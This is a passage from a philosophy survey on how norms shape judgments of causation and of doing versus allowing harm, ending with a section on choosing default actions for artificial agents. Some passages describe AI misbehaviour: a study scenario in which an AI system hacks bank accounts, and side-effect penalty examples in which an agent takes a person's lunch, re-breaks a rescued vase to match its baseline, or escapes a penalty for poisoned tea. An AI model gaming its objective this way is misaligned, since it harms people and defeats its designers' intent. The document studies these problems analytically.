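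### Other people's habits and one's own

The responsibility view makes different predictions from the view that people combine rules and statistics into one overall judgment of what is normal. On the second view, unusual behaviour should seem more causal even when it breaks no rule. Craig Roxborough and Jill Cumby tested this by changing the pen story so that professors always take pens and assistants never do. Compared with Knobe and Fraser's study, the professor's rating differed significantly but the assistant's did not. Roxborough and Cumby concluded that statistics matter as well as rules.

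Sytsma and colleagues were not convinced. One of the two studies had only 18 participants, and the comparison between students in two countries was unplanned. They also distinguished what is typical of a group from what is typical of the agent.

They predicted that the group's habits would make no difference, because "everybody was doing it" is a poor excuse. They expected the agent's own habits to matter, but in the opposite direction from what a theory of abnormality suggests. A habitual jaywalker seems more responsible for an accident than someone who jaywalks once, because the habit made an eventual accident more likely. They tested these predictions in a series of experiments on the pen story, the first with 151 people who each read one of three versions, and report that the results supported the responsibility view.

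Halpern and Hitchcock suspected that a neighbour's reputation for breaking promises would make her less of a cause of the flowers' death. If Sytsma and his colleagues are right, her reputation should make her more of a cause, and her past behaviour would be a poor guide to her default. But the pen story is about an act, and people might judge a habitual omission differently.

*Following the FAD* compares people's answers with three formal theories: the 2005 HP definition, Hitchcock's theory of self-contained networks, and Halpern and Hitchcock's normality ordering. None of them matches ordinary judgments in several variations on a simple scenario. The paper draws on the responsibility view to bring the two theories that use norms into line with people's answers. So adding information about norms makes a theory fit people's answers only if it is the right information.

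### A measure based on imagined alternatives

Norms might also affect causal judgments because people tend to imagine changing exceptional features of an event rather than routine ones. Kahneman and Tversky found this tendency when they asked people to complete the thought "if only..." about a man killed in a car crash after leaving work early or taking an unusual route.

Icard and Knobe (2016), in *Causality, Normality, and Sampling Propensity*, proposed that people imagine alternatives at random but are more likely to imagine normal ones. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, developed the idea into a measure of how strong a cause seems. Suppose someone is judging whether an event caused an outcome. She repeatedly imagines the event either happening or not happening, depending on how normal each seems. When she imagines it not happening, she checks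 whether the outcome would have failed with everything else as it was. When she imagines it happening, she lets the other causes vary and checks whether the outcome still occurs. The strength of the cause is the proportion of checks that succeed:

strength = (1 − c) × N + c × S.

Here c is how normal the event is, from 0 to 1. N is 1 if the outcome would not have happened without the event and 0 otherwise. S is the probability of the outcome given the event, when the other causes vary according to how normal they are.

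If there is one other cause, with normality a, the formula becomes

(1 − c) + c × a

when the outcome needs both causes, and simply c when either is enough.

Suppose that taking a pen has a normality of 0.9 for someone who may take one and 0.2 for someone who may not. In the original story, the strength of the professor's act is (1 − 0.2) + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98, and the strength of the assistant's act is (1 − 0.9) + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. The table also shows what happens if we change the rule, or if either person's taking a pen would have been enough to cause the problem.

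| Who may take pens? | Professor, both needed | Assistant, both needed | Professor, either enough | Assistant, either enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the assistant | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Only the professor | 0.28 | 0.98 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Neither | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

When both acts are needed, prohibiting the professor from taking pens raises his score from 0.91 to 0.98, an effect psychologists call abnormal inflation. The prohibition also lowers the assistant's score from 0.91 to 0.28, although her own conduct is the same. Psychologists call this drop supersession. With these weights, most of the gap between the two scores comes from the fall in the assistant's score.

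Knobe, Icard and colleagues tested a further prediction on 1,008 people, that inflation would be greater when the other person also violates a norm. In the table, breaking a rule adds only 0.07 to the professor's score if the assistant is allowed to take pens, but 0.56 if she isn't. The experiment supported the prediction.

More surprisingly, the measure predicts that when either cause is enough, the abnormal event should seem a weaker cause than the normal one. *Normality and actual causal strength* calls this abnormal deflation and reports two studies that found it. Kirfel and Lagnado (2018), in *Statistical norm effects in causal cognition*, found a similar pattern when they varied how often something happens instead of whether it breaks a rule. People rated the unusual cause higher when the outcome needed both causes and lower when either was enough. Frequency therefore seems to affect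 some causal judgments, even if it makes little difference in the pen case.

Blame alone does not explain deflation, because a rule-breaker is no less to blame than someone who followed the rules. Halpern and Hitchcock's grades don't explain it either. When each cause is enough on its own, both have the same witness, the world in which neither event happens, so both get the same grade.

Deflation also makes this measure a poor basis for the threshold rule, which counts an agent as doing harm if his conduct is a strong enough cause. Suppose a murderer and an authorised executioner shoot a prisoner at the same moment, and either shot alone would kill him. Using the weights from the pen example, the murderer's shot has a strength of 0.2 and the executioner's 0.9. With the threshold at 0.5, only the executioner would count as doing harm.

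### Ending a life or allowing it to end

In the experiments described so far, participants judged what caused an outcome. Cushman, Knobe and Sinnott-Armstrong (2008), in *Moral appraisals affect doing/allowing judgments*, tested whether people's moral judgments also affect whether they see someone as doing or allowing something.

In one of their stories, retold by Knobe, Dr. Bennett is treating an unconscious homeless man whose organs have failed. With a respirator and some attention from the doctor, the man could live for a week or two, but he would never wake up. In one version, Dr. Bennett thinks the man deserves to die with dignity and should not spend his last days attached to a machine. In the other, he thinks "this bum deserves to die" and is wasting the doctor's time and resources. In both versions he disconnects the respirator, and the man quickly dies.

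Each participant read one version and picked the better of two descriptions, one using the word "ended" for what the doctor did to the man's life and the other using "allowed". People who read about dignity tended to choose "allowed", and people who read the contemptuous version tended to choose "ended". Cushman and his colleagues found the same effect with other methods and concluded that people more readily see morally bad behaviour as doing than as allowing.

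In both versions, the doctor makes the same movements, knows the same things and wants the man to die. The respirator would have kept running if he had left it alone, so an inertial default (what happens if the agent keeps still) implies that he does harm in both. A rule about when doctors may disconnect respirators would also treat the versions alike unless it depended on the doctors' reasons. To match people's answers, a normality ordering would have to rank motives as well as actions.

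Among people who read about dignity, those who thought euthanasia was generally wrong were less likely to say that the doctor allowed the death. Everyone in this group read the same story, so the story cannot explain their disagreement. But the correlation doesn't show which judgment came first. Some may have thought euthanasia wrong because they already saw disconnecting a respirator as ending a life.

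A later study, *How do people use ‘killing’, ‘letting die’ and related bioethical concepts?* (2020), asked 184 medical students and professionals and 122 laypeople to describe what doctors did in end-of-life scenarios. Their descriptions depended heavily on whether the patient had consented. Laypeople were also influenced, less strongly, by whether the doctor acted or omitted to act, while the medical group relied on consent alone. This may explain why people treat the doctor who switches off a ventilator differently from the enemy who does the same, since the patient has agreed only to the doctor's action.

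In *Intention, temporal order, and moral judgments*, Sinnott-Armstrong, Mallon and colleagues found that an agent's intentions affected whether people judged an act wrong. Whether people classified the act as a killing depended instead on the order in which its good and bad effects occurred. The researchers inferred that people do not base the moral judgment on the classification.

### Acts and omissions when nothing is at stake

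If people distinguished doing from allowing only by how wrong the conduct was, the distinction should disappear when nobody does anything wrong. Cushman and Young tested this with matched stories, some about life and death and others about trivial matters. In one pair, Ed and Jack are each driving five sick people to hospital with a cord hanging from the car. Ed's cord knocks a climber off the road and down a cliff. Jack could slow down so that a falling climber can grab the cord, but he drives on. In the trivial versions, a rock replaces the climber and the driver is going to the theatre.

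Twenty people judged the serious stories and another twenty the trivial ones. Both groups rated the agent's causal role from 1 (very much) to 7 (not at all), and his conduct from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory).

| Judgment | Acts | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Causal role, serious stories | 2.27 | 4.20 |
| Causal role, trivial stories | 1.80 | 3.79 |
| Moral status, serious stories | 3.74 | 4.58 |
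| Moral status, trivial stories | 4.13 | 4.11 |

People saw no moral difference between knocking a rock off a road and failing to stop it from falling, but they judged the act much more of a cause than the omission. The causal gap was about two points in both sets of stories. Wrongdoing therefore cannot be the only reason acts seem more causal than omissions.

In 2019, Paul Henne and colleagues offered an explanation that relies on a different kind of normality. On their account, people treat inaction as normal, so they more readily imagine that someone who acted had done nothing than that someone who did nothing had acted. If so, people should judge an omission to be a weaker cause than an act when the outcome requires both, but a stronger cause when either is enough. They found both effects. This supports Hitchcock's rule of thumb that keeping still tends to be the default, at least as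 a description of how people think.

Cushman and Young also asked whether the causal gap produces the moral one. If it does, the moral gap should shrink when an agent tries to cause harm and fails, because he has then caused no harm. They had 500 people rate how wrong various acts and omissions were, from 1 to 7. In one story, a burglar escapes from a policeman either by knocking over a barrel or by not stopping it from falling. When the harm was intended and occurred, acts scored 5.68 and omissions 5.51. For failed attempts, acts scored 4.86 and omissions 5.15, so the gap reversed. They had predicted that it would shrink, but it was only 0.17 points to begin with, so even a small change could remove it.

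Their third experiment gives stronger support. Earlier research had found that people care more about causation when they decide on punishment than when they judge wrongness. Most people would punish a drunk driver who kills a child more than one who hits a tree, although both behaved equally badly. So if acts seem worse than omissions because they seem more causal, the gap between them should be larger for punishment. The gap was 1.34 points for punishment and 0.97 for wrongness.

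### Enabling harm

People may also give inconsistent answers because "doing" and "allowing" are not the only options. Barry, Lindauer and Øverland, in *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*, think that some conduct is neither. They used four stories in which a cart rolls down a hill and injures Tom:

- **Push:** John pushes the cart.
- **Stay back:** The cart is already rolling, and John does not put a rock in its way.
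- **Interpose:** John puts down a rock that stops Tom from getting out of the way.
- **Remove:** John removes a rock that would have stopped the cart.

Each story had a culpable version, in which John knows what will happen and could easily avoid it, and an innocent version, in which nobody could expect him to know. In each of three experiments, 240 people read one version, 30 per version. One group chose between doing and allowing, another could also choose enabling, and the third rated from 1 to 7 whether John should compensate Tom.

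| Story | "Doing", two options | "Doing", three options | "Allowing", three options | "Enabling", three options | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push, culpable | 83% | 80% | 7% | 13% | 6.2 |
| Push, innocent | 57% | 33% | 13% | 53% | 4.9 |
| Stay back, culpable | 10% | 3% | 77% | 20% | 4.3 |
| Stay back, innocent | 7% | 3% | 80% | 17% | 2.6 |
| Interpose, culpable | 60% | 33% | 13% | 53% | 6.0 |
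| Interpose, innocent | 40% | 7% | 17% | 77% | 2.6 |
| Remove, culpable | 63% | 33% | 30% | 37% | 5.9 |
| Remove, innocent | 20% | 13% | 23% | 63% | 2.5 |

The culpable version of Stay back is a good test of the cause rule, under which someone who wrongly fails to prevent a harm counts as doing it. John knowingly leaves Tom to be injured when he could prevent it without any sacrifice, yet 90% of people said he allowed the harm. They could condemn his omission without calling it doing, as the repair with two orderings also allows.

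Culpability had a much more visible effect when John removed the rock. In the experiment with two options, 63% said he did harm when he knew what would happen, but only 20% said so when he could not have known. When each story was analysed separately, the effect was statistically significant only in Push and Remove. But almost everyone chose "allowing" in Stay back, and with 30 people per version, a small effect there would be easy to miss. Barry and colleagues also acknowledge that the difference could be due to John's ability to foresee the harm rather than his guilt.

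They argue that Interpose and Remove are cases of enabling. On Barry and Øverland's account, an agent who does harm starts a complete causal process that leads to it. An agent who enables harm also acts, but no complete process connects the action to the harm. The answers about compensation give this view some support. When John was culpable, people thought he owed about as much for enabling as for doing, but when he was innocent, they thought he owed no more for enabling than for allowing.

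The innocent version of Push fits their account poorly. John starts a complete process by pushing the cart, so he should count as doing harm, yet 53% said that he enabled the harm. Some people may have chosen "enabling" because it sounds less harsh, in which case the third option does not stop moral judgments from affecting the classification.

### When one of the agents is an AI system

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, studied how people divide causal responsibility between humans and AI systems. In their basic story, a user tells an AI system to generate money, and the system does so by hacking bank accounts. Fifty people rated how much each caused the losses, from 0 to 100. The average causal rating was 80.4 for the AI system and 42.2 for the user, and the blame ratings were 78.4 and 45.

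This could be a norm effect, since only the system did anything wrong. But the system also acted later in the chain of events and chose the harmful method, which could explain the result too. Of the participants' explanations for their answers, 18% mentioned norm violations, 20% mentioned autonomy, and 26% mentioned intention or foresight.

Another experiment, with about 160 people, varied how much the system decided for itself:

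| What the AI system decided | AI system as a cause | User as a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the user ordered the hacking | 62.2 | 82.0 |
| The method | 79.5 | 50.9 |
| The goal and the method | 78.1 | 48.0 |

When the user ordered the hacking, both the user and the system broke a norm. People rated the user as more of a cause, even though the system's action was closer to the losses. Carro and Lagnado think this is because the system seemed to lack autonomy. In a similar earlier study in which both agents were human, people tended instead to choose the person who carried out the order. A normality ordering that ranks only whether each agent broke a rule would not capture this difference.

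Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that the AI system gave the instructions and the human did the hacking. People consistently judged the human to be more causal, even when the human and the system did the same thing. In a further experiment, they added the system's developer to the story. People rated the developer as highly causal even though the developer was far from the losses, and adding the developer lowered their ratings of the user but not of the AI system.

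## Whether a line drawn with moral norms can carry moral weight

People's moral judgments affect what they call a cause and, in some cases, whether they say that a doctor ended a life or allowed it to end. A causal model can reproduce these answers if it includes moral norms. But the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing is supposed to help explain why some conduct is wrong. If we must know what is wrong before we can tell doing from allowing, the doctrine may not help explain why it is wrong.

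### The charge of circularity

Under the cause rule, an agent does harm if some world without the harm is at least as normal as the actual one. Suppose that what people morally ought to do sets the normality ordering. The charge is then:

1. According to the doctrine, doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it because it is doing harm.
2. A fact about someone's conduct can help explain why the conduct was wrong only if that fact does not itself depend on the conduct's being wrong.
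3. Under the cause rule with a moral ordering, whether someone did harm depends on whether the conduct was wrong.
4. So the fact that someone did harm cannot help explain why the conduct was wrong, and the rule cannot support the doctrine.

In the mountain rescue case, the worker can get two injured men to hospital only by pushing a boulder towards a third. A defender of the doctrine thinks she must not push it, so he ranks the world where she leaves it alone as more normal, and pushing it counts as doing harm. A consequentialist thinks she ought to push it, so he ranks that world as less normal, and the same rule implies that by pushing she merely allows the third man to be crushed. Each gets back the verdict he started with, so the rule gives neither a reason to change his mind.

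The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on doing and allowing makes the same point about killing and letting die. If killing is worse by definition, we have settled whether it is worse "in a trivial, circular, uninteresting way". The entry also gives two counterexamples to any such definition. Parents who fail to feed their children behave appallingly, but they let the children die rather than kill them. And people talk of killing in self-defence even when they think the killing is acceptable.

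The cause rule handles some cases of self-defence because it accepts ties in normality. If a woman may shoot an attacker but doesn't have to, holding her fire is as normal as shooting, so the rule correctly implies that she does harm. But suppose a police officer has a duty to shoot a gunman who is about to kill hostages. The world where he holds his fire is then less normal than the one where he shoots, so the rule implies that he merely allows the gunman to die. The rule still counts the parents as doing harm.

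Causation can depend on morality without circularity. Fearnley (2023), in *What Would Have Been and What Should Have Been*, argues that causal facts partly depend on moral facts and moral facts partly depend on causal facts, and she acknowledges that this looks circular. But it is circular only if the same moral fact both helps determine a causal fact and depends on it. Barry's promise to water Alice's plant gives him a duty to do so. That duty helps make his failure to water it a cause of the plant's death, which in turn helps make him responsible for the death. We can establish the duty without first knowing who is responsible.

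### Promises and property

A defender of the cause rule could therefore limit it to norms that we can identify without knowing who did harm and who allowed it, such as promises and written rules about office pens. But such norms may be bad. Fearnley imagines a society that expects women, and not men, to do the housework. If an omission counts as a cause because it breaches a norm, a woman who leaves the house untidy is causally responsible for the mess, while a man who does the same is not. We can reject this norm because it treats women unfairly, which is a moral judgment but not one about doing and allowing.

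The norm against pushing people into deep water is more troublesome. We can tell whether someone has broken it without deciding who did harm. But people also ought to pull a drowning person out when they easily can, and the doctrine implies that the first duty is stricter than the second. If we say that it is stricter because pushing is doing harm, our explanation is circular, since the norms were meant to tell doing harm from allowing it. A promise cannot explain the difference either, because people have a duty not to push strangers into rivers whether or not they have promised.

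A line drawn with property norms may be better able to carry moral weight. In *If This Is My Body*, Woollard (2013) describes Bob, who has a poisonous snakebite and will die unless he gets to hospital. A boulder is rolling towards Victor, who is trapped, and a parked car is in the boulder's path. Bob drives the car away to reach the hospital, and the boulder kills Victor. Woollard thinks that Bob merely allows this death if the car is his own, but does harm if the car is Victor's, even though Bob's movements are the same in both cases.

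On her account, a harm comes about through a sequence of facts, such as a boulder's rolling down a hill and hitting someone. An agent does harm if a fact about his behaviour is part of the sequence, and allows it if every relevant fact about his behaviour is only a background condition. The absence of a barrier is normally a background condition, but it becomes part of the sequence if the barrier belonged to the victim. So someone who withdraws his own money from a bank account allows harm, even if the interest has fed a village for over a year. If the money belonged to the villagers, he would be doing harm by taking it.

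This use of norms is not circular, because we can find out who bought a car before deciding whether Bob did harm. It is also limited. A lifeguard who stays on the bank fails to use her own body to save the swimmer, so on this account she allows the drowning despite her duty. This holds only if her duty does not make her effort belong to the swimmer. If every duty to help made the helper's effort belong to the person in need, nobody could wrongly allow harm, and Woollard's account would share the cause rule's main defect.

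Woollard also uses belonging to justify the doctrine. For my body to belong to me, my needs and wishes must count for more than other people's in deciding what happens to it. She argues that this requires two protections, though strong enough reasons can override both:

- Other people may not damage my body whenever that would do more good than harm. This is a constraint against doing harm.
- Other people's needs may not oblige me to use my body for their benefit whenever that would do more good. This is a permission to allow harm.

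Quinn had already argued that people's bodies would not really be theirs unless their rights against being harmed were stronger than their rights to be helped. Frances Howard-Snyder objected that his argument didn't show why we should divide rights in this way, since we could equally give rights concerning the upper half of the body priority over those concerning the lower half. Woollard's two protections answer this objection, because each corresponds to one side of the doctrine.

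A critic could still say that "belonging" is just the doctrine under another name. Our bodies might belong to us only in a weaker sense that protects them equally against harm that others do and harm that others allow. Woollard replies that I would then have to use my body to keep other people's bodies safe, and they would have to do the same for me, so none of us would be free to use our own. She admits that her argument is conditional, and that a full theory must also explain why our bodies belong to us.

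So someone who rejects the doctrine can consistently reject belonging in Woollard's sense, but must then deny that even their own body belongs to them. Her account also explains a difference between trees and people that a restatement of the doctrine would not. Most people think destroying a rare tree is harder to justify than letting it be destroyed. Yet it seems permissible to destroy one such tree to save several, but not to kill one person to save several. Woollard explains this by saying that a person has authority over her own body, while the only reason to protect a tree is that its destruction would be bad.

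### Norms that are not moral

Using frequency, inertia or proper functioning to set the ordering avoids the circularity, but these norms misclassify some cases. Under a frequency norm, a torturer can count as merely allowing torture if his colleagues would usually do the same. Under a default of keeping still, a man who suffocates a woman by staying on her chest similarly counts as merely allowing her to suffocate.

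Even a non-moral norm that classified every case correctly would leave open why the line between doing and allowing harm matters. In *Cause and Norm*, Hitchcock and Knobe imagine a company whose rich, corrupt owners sell dolls that most families can't afford. An employee who breaks the production rules may do nothing morally wrong. But the rules keep the factory efficient, so they work much like norms of proper functioning, which affect people's causal judgments. If her breach makes her a cause of some harm, it does not follow that her conduct needed a special justification.

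Inertia may seem more relevant to morality, because if a harm would have happened without me, my presence might add nothing to my responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives Jonathan Bennett's answer that someone who could have prevented a harm and chose not to is in a very different position from someone who had nothing to do with it.

Bennett's own line depends on how many of the ways an agent could have moved would have led to the harm, and he thinks it obvious that this number has no moral significance. Woollard disagrees. Requiring Bob to put his car in the boulder's path makes him do something quite specific with what belongs to him, while requiring him only to refrain from pushing the boulder leaves him free to do almost anything else. A line drawn without moral norms can therefore matter morally if we add a separate moral premise, here that people should be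 free to use what is theirs. This avoids the circle because we can work out how much freedom each requirement leaves Bob without knowing whether he acted wrongly.

### The line as a summary

Another reply gives up the idea that doing harm explains why conduct is wrong. We could instead use "doing" as a label for harms that people are especially responsible for, and "allowing" for the rest. The label would then summarise a judgment about responsibility, so it could depend on moral norms as long as nobody also counted it as a reason for that judgment.

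The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a related proposal by Colombo, who suggests that the distinction is a useful heuristic for spotting cases in which agents are especially responsible for harm. It is supposed to be reliable in standard cases but less so in unusual or underdescribed ones. But a heuristic has to be easier to apply than the judgment it replaces. If we must work out who was responsible before we can tell doing from allowing, the distinction saves no work. Colombo's proposal therefore needs a line we can draw independently, just as the doctrine does.

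Lawyers have a similar dispute about proximate cause, the requirement that a harm be closely enough connected to the defendant's conduct for the law to hold him liable. According to *Proximate Cause Explained*, legal realists think judges use this requirement to disguise a moral judgment, not as a premise in their reasoning. The paper rejects this view as extreme but accepts that questions about proximate cause are often deeply normative. For doing and allowing, the equivalent view would be that "she did harm" only ever means "she is to blame". That cannot be right, because people can call a knowing failure to stop a rolling cart "allowing" and still think the person owes the victim compensation.

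Samuel Scheffler argues that we cannot treat the line as a mere summary. In his view, holding people to moral requirements means expecting them to regulate their own conduct, so we must already attach special importance to what they do as opposed to what they allow. If he is right, responsibility presupposes some distinction between doing and allowing, but he does not specify which one, so his argument doesn't support drawing the line with a normality ordering.

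### What the concept of a cause is for

Hitchcock and Knobe defend the influence of norms on causal judgments by asking why people need the concept of actual causation. The structural equations already let us predict what will happen and work out what would have happened otherwise. *Cause and Norm* proposes that we use judgments of actual causation to pick out suitable targets for intervention.

Suppose a journal rejects a philosophy paper because the reviewer thinks no page should contain the word "and" more than three times. The authors could have avoided rejection by getting a different reviewer or by removing nearly every "and". Only the first strategy is likely to help with future papers, so it makes sense to name the reviewer's odd views as the cause. Hitchcock and Knobe give a separate argument for each kind of norm:

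- **Statistical norms:** changing what is unusual tends to work in other cases too, because the usual conditions will probably recur.
- **Moral norms:** it is better to correct something bad than to make something good worse. Stopping Professor Smith from taking pens is better than depriving the assistant, who is allowed to take them.
- **Proper functioning:** restoring a system to its design is less likely to create new problems. If Lauren forgets to oil the machines, sending Jane to do it may leave Jane's own job undone.

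They offer this to justify having the concept, not to define "cause", and they accept that it will sometimes pick out a poor target. Fischer (2023), in *Actual Causation and the Challenge of Purpose*, gives the example of a meteor that hits Suzy's house and kills her. The meteor is the abnormal event, but the best way to save her would have been to get her out of the house. There is also evidence that norms affect causal judgments even when they don't help identify what to change. *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias* reports five preregistered experiments with 2,688 participants, who judged people to be more causal if they broke norms that were silly or unrelated to the outcome.

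Even if the concept of actual causation usually picks out good targets for intervention, a moral constraint needs something else. In Fischer's example, Suzy's rock shatters a bottle just before Billy's would have. Saving the bottle would have required stopping both of them, so knowing whose rock hit it would not have helped. It does matter for deciding who is responsible, at least on a retributive view, which treats holding wrongdoers responsible as valuable in itself. Fischer concludes that a concept designed for choosing interventions may differ from one designed for assigning responsibility, and suggests that we may need more than one concept of actual causation.

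The same is true of Sassan, who shot Victor while a second assassin stood ready to do it. A bodyguard would have needed to stop both assassins, but only Sassan killed Victor. The constraint against doing harm also applies before anyone acts. A fence that holds back boulders might be the best way to prevent deaths on the mountain road, but knowing that doesn't help the rescue worker decide whether she may push the boulder in front of her.

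One could bring the two purposes together by treating moral judgment as another way of changing behaviour. Moritz Schlick understood blame roughly this way, though Hitchcock and Knobe note that most philosophers think his account discredited. This view would also be an odd basis for the doctrine, since we would then keep the constraint only for its consequences, namely better behaviour.

Their argument better supports the repair with two orderings, which uses duties only to decide which allowings are causes. If a lifeguard fails to rescue a swimmer, it makes more sense to retrain her than to ask every passer-by to patrol the beach. That is a good reason to call her omission a cause of the death, but it doesn't require us to say she drowned the swimmer.

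### Is causation still objective?

Many people think that what caused a death is a matter of fact that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks ought to have happened. Halpern and Hitchcock list five ways norms might threaten this view. Causation could become subjective, because people disagree about what is normal, and socially constructed, because institutions create some norms. It could become value-laden, because some norms are moral, and context-dependent, because the conversation may determine which norm applies. It could also become vague, because normality comes in degrees.

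They reply that critics should look for objectivity in the causal structure. Once we have chosen suitable variables, an objectively correct set of equations describes that structure. Judgments of actual causation, which attribute responsibility after the event, can have all five features without making the structure any less objective. People also can't choose norms however they like. A lawyer who relies on a default in court, for example, has to give reasons for it.

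Fearnley argues that some norms do not depend on human minds, so someone who believes in objective causation could use those and leave out the rest. But she argues that we also need norms to decide which variables and values belong in a model. If so, Halpern and Hitchcock's condition that we first choose suitable variables already lets in some of what they wanted to keep out of the equations.

Their reply may be enough for a theory of causal judgment, but it doesn't help the cause rule. If judgments of actual causation already attribute responsibility in light of moral norms, they can't be an independent reason to attribute it. The objective part of the model avoids this problem. People with different moral views can agree on whether Victor would have lived if Sassan had not fired and the second assassin had still held back, because the answer follows from the equations.

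The five features also differ in how much they damage a moral line. Property and promises are partly social creations but still give people real duties, and a constraint can be useful even if its edges are vague. Context-dependence is more serious. When hospital managers discuss a patient's death, the relevant norm might be their policy, and when the family discusses it, the norm might be what a decent doctor would do. The same doctor could then count as having done harm in one conversation and as having merely allowed it in the other, but she needed to know what she was permitted to do before either took place.

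## Choosing a default action for an artificial agent

Somebody has to choose a machine's default action, meaning the action (possibly none) against which to compare what the machine does. A doctor, by contrast, usually has some idea of what her hospital and profession expect before she acts. Several formal definitions of harm already require a default action, and changing it can change whether an action counts as harmful.

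### Why a machine has no state of rest

For a human agent, the simplest default was keeping still. It led to the wrong verdict on the man sitting on the woman's chest, but anyone could see whether he was moving. Software has no body to keep still, so the nearest equivalent is "no operation", a step at which the program issues no command. What happens next depends on the equipment it controls. If a heating program issues no command, the boiler may stay on. If a steering program issues none on a bend, the car leaves the road. Engineers also build controllers with a timer that shuts the equipment down unless the program keeps resetting it, so issuing no command stops the process.

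The same difficulty arose with the helicopter pilot who lets go of the controls. But most people can safely do nothing most of the time, whereas an agent in charge of a running process is always in the pilot's position. Some agents now have this kind of ongoing responsibility. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes "always-on agents", each with its own computer, whose users give them goals and define what they may do on their own.

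Frequency is no safer a basis for choosing the default action, because a machine usually does what its developer trained it to do, and the next version may do something else. A person's habits mostly form without the help of whoever later judges her. If a developer trains an agent never to interfere with other programs, not interfering becomes statistically normal for that agent, but this norm partly reflects the developer's own policy.

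### Penalties for side effects

Designers of agents that learn from rewards have faced this problem in practice. An agent trained to fetch a box may knock over a vase on the way, because its reward doesn't depend on the vase. One remedy is to penalize the agent for changing the world, which requires a baseline state to compare the result with.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) measures change by what the agent can still bring about. The reachability of a state s from a state s̃ is

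R(s̃; s) = max E[γᴺ],

where N is the number of steps it takes to get from s̃ to s, γ is a number between 0 and 1, and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could behave. If γ is 0.9, a state exactly two steps away scores 0.81, and a state that the agent can never reach scores 0. Once the vase is in pieces, every state with an intact vase scores 0. As γ approaches 1, the measure becomes the probability of ever getting there.

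To turn this into a penalty, the designer still has to choose a baseline state for measuring the loss. Each of the three obvious candidates can reward bad behaviour.

One possible baseline is the starting state. The agent is then penalized for every change since it was switched on, including changes that people make. If someone in the kitchen starts eating her lunch, the agent can reduce its penalty by taking her sandwich away.

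The second baseline is inaction, the state the world would be in if the agent had never done anything. This removes the reason to interfere with lunch, but it creates a reason to undo good work. Suppose the agent earns a reward for saving a vase from a conveyor belt that would have smashed it. In the baseline the vase is broken, so once the agent has its reward, it can match the baseline again by putting the vase back on the belt.

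The third baseline is stepwise inaction, the state that would follow if the agent did nothing at this step, given everything it has already done. Here, putting the vase back counts as a change, because the vase would otherwise have stayed safe. But the agent's earlier acts become part of the baseline. If it poisons a teapot in the morning, the afternoon's baseline includes poisoned tea, so the agent gets no penalty for failing to warn anyone. It gets the full penalty for the poisoning only if the morning's comparison extends far enough ahead to include the victim drinking the tea.

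### Harm compared with a default action

Side-effect penalties treat all change alike, whether or not it hurts anyone. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, instead compare how well off a person is with how well off she would have been if the agent had taken a default action. For an action a in circumstances x with outcome y, the harm is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}.

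Here ā is the default action, y* is an outcome that might have followed from it, and U is the person's utility. The sum runs over all such outcomes; Richens and colleagues write an integral, which also covers continuous outcomes. An outcome counts only if the person would have been better off with it, and it is weighted by its probability given what actually happened. Benefit has the same formula with the two utilities swapped.

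Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% recover in total (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8). Treatment 2 has the same recovery rate, but it kills the other 20%. The default action is no treatment. A recovery is worth 1 and a death 0.

| | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
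|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion who recover | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Expected benefit | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Expected harm | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

Treatment 1 harms nobody, because anyone who dies after it would have died anyway. Treatment 2 kills a fifth of patients, and half of those would have recovered on their own, so its expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. For both treatments, benefit minus harm equals the gain in recoveries, 0.3. Richens and colleagues prove that this always holds, which is why an agent that only maximizes expected utility has no preference between the two treatments. They propose maximizing U − λh instead, where λ is the agent's aversion to harm. If λ is 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7.

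They also apply the measure to a statistical model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, with a dose of zero as the default. A dose slightly below the most effective one reduces expected harm by 90% and loses only 2% of the effect.

Penalizing bad outcomes more heavily would not reliably prevent needless harm. An action is needlessly harmful if another action would have been at least as good for the person on average and less harmful. Under fairly weak conditions, if an agent's objective ignores what would have happened otherwise, some change in the environment will provably make a needlessly harmful action optimal.

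The measure still depends on the default action, ā. Suppose treatment 1 becomes standard care, and we make it the default. Half of untreated patients die, and treatment 1 would have cured 60% of them, so withholding treatment now has an expected harm of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Before the change, its expected harm was zero, though the disease and the drugs are the same. Under this formula, allowing someone to die counts as harm only if the default action might have saved him.

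Richens and colleagues suggest choosing the default to suit the question. We might compare a medicine with a placebo to measure the harm it causes, and a negligent decision with standard clinical policy. In another of their examples, Alice asks an AI assistant to manage an $80 investment, and the default is to leave the investment as it is. A sufficiently risk-averse assistant would cancel the investment to avoid a possible loss. Relative to this default, the cancellation harms Alice whenever the investment would have paid more than $80. The default seems right here because Alice chose the investment herself, but it would be harder to justify if she had never seen it.

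### Harm compared with a default level of welfare

The formula always gives zero harm when the agent takes the default action, because there is no difference to measure. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object that people can do harm while doing what they should. In their example, a doctor prescribes the recommended drug, and the patient has a very rare allergic reaction that is far worse than the original illness. The doctor clearly harmed the patient, but the formula gives zero harm if following the guidelines is the default.

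Their own definition attaches the default to the outcome instead of the action. They give each outcome a utility between 0 and 1 and choose a default utility, d. An event X = x that leads to outcome o harms a person if it meets two conditions:

- H1: the utility of o is lower than d.
- H2: for some alternative x′ and some better outcome o′, the fact that X was x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′.

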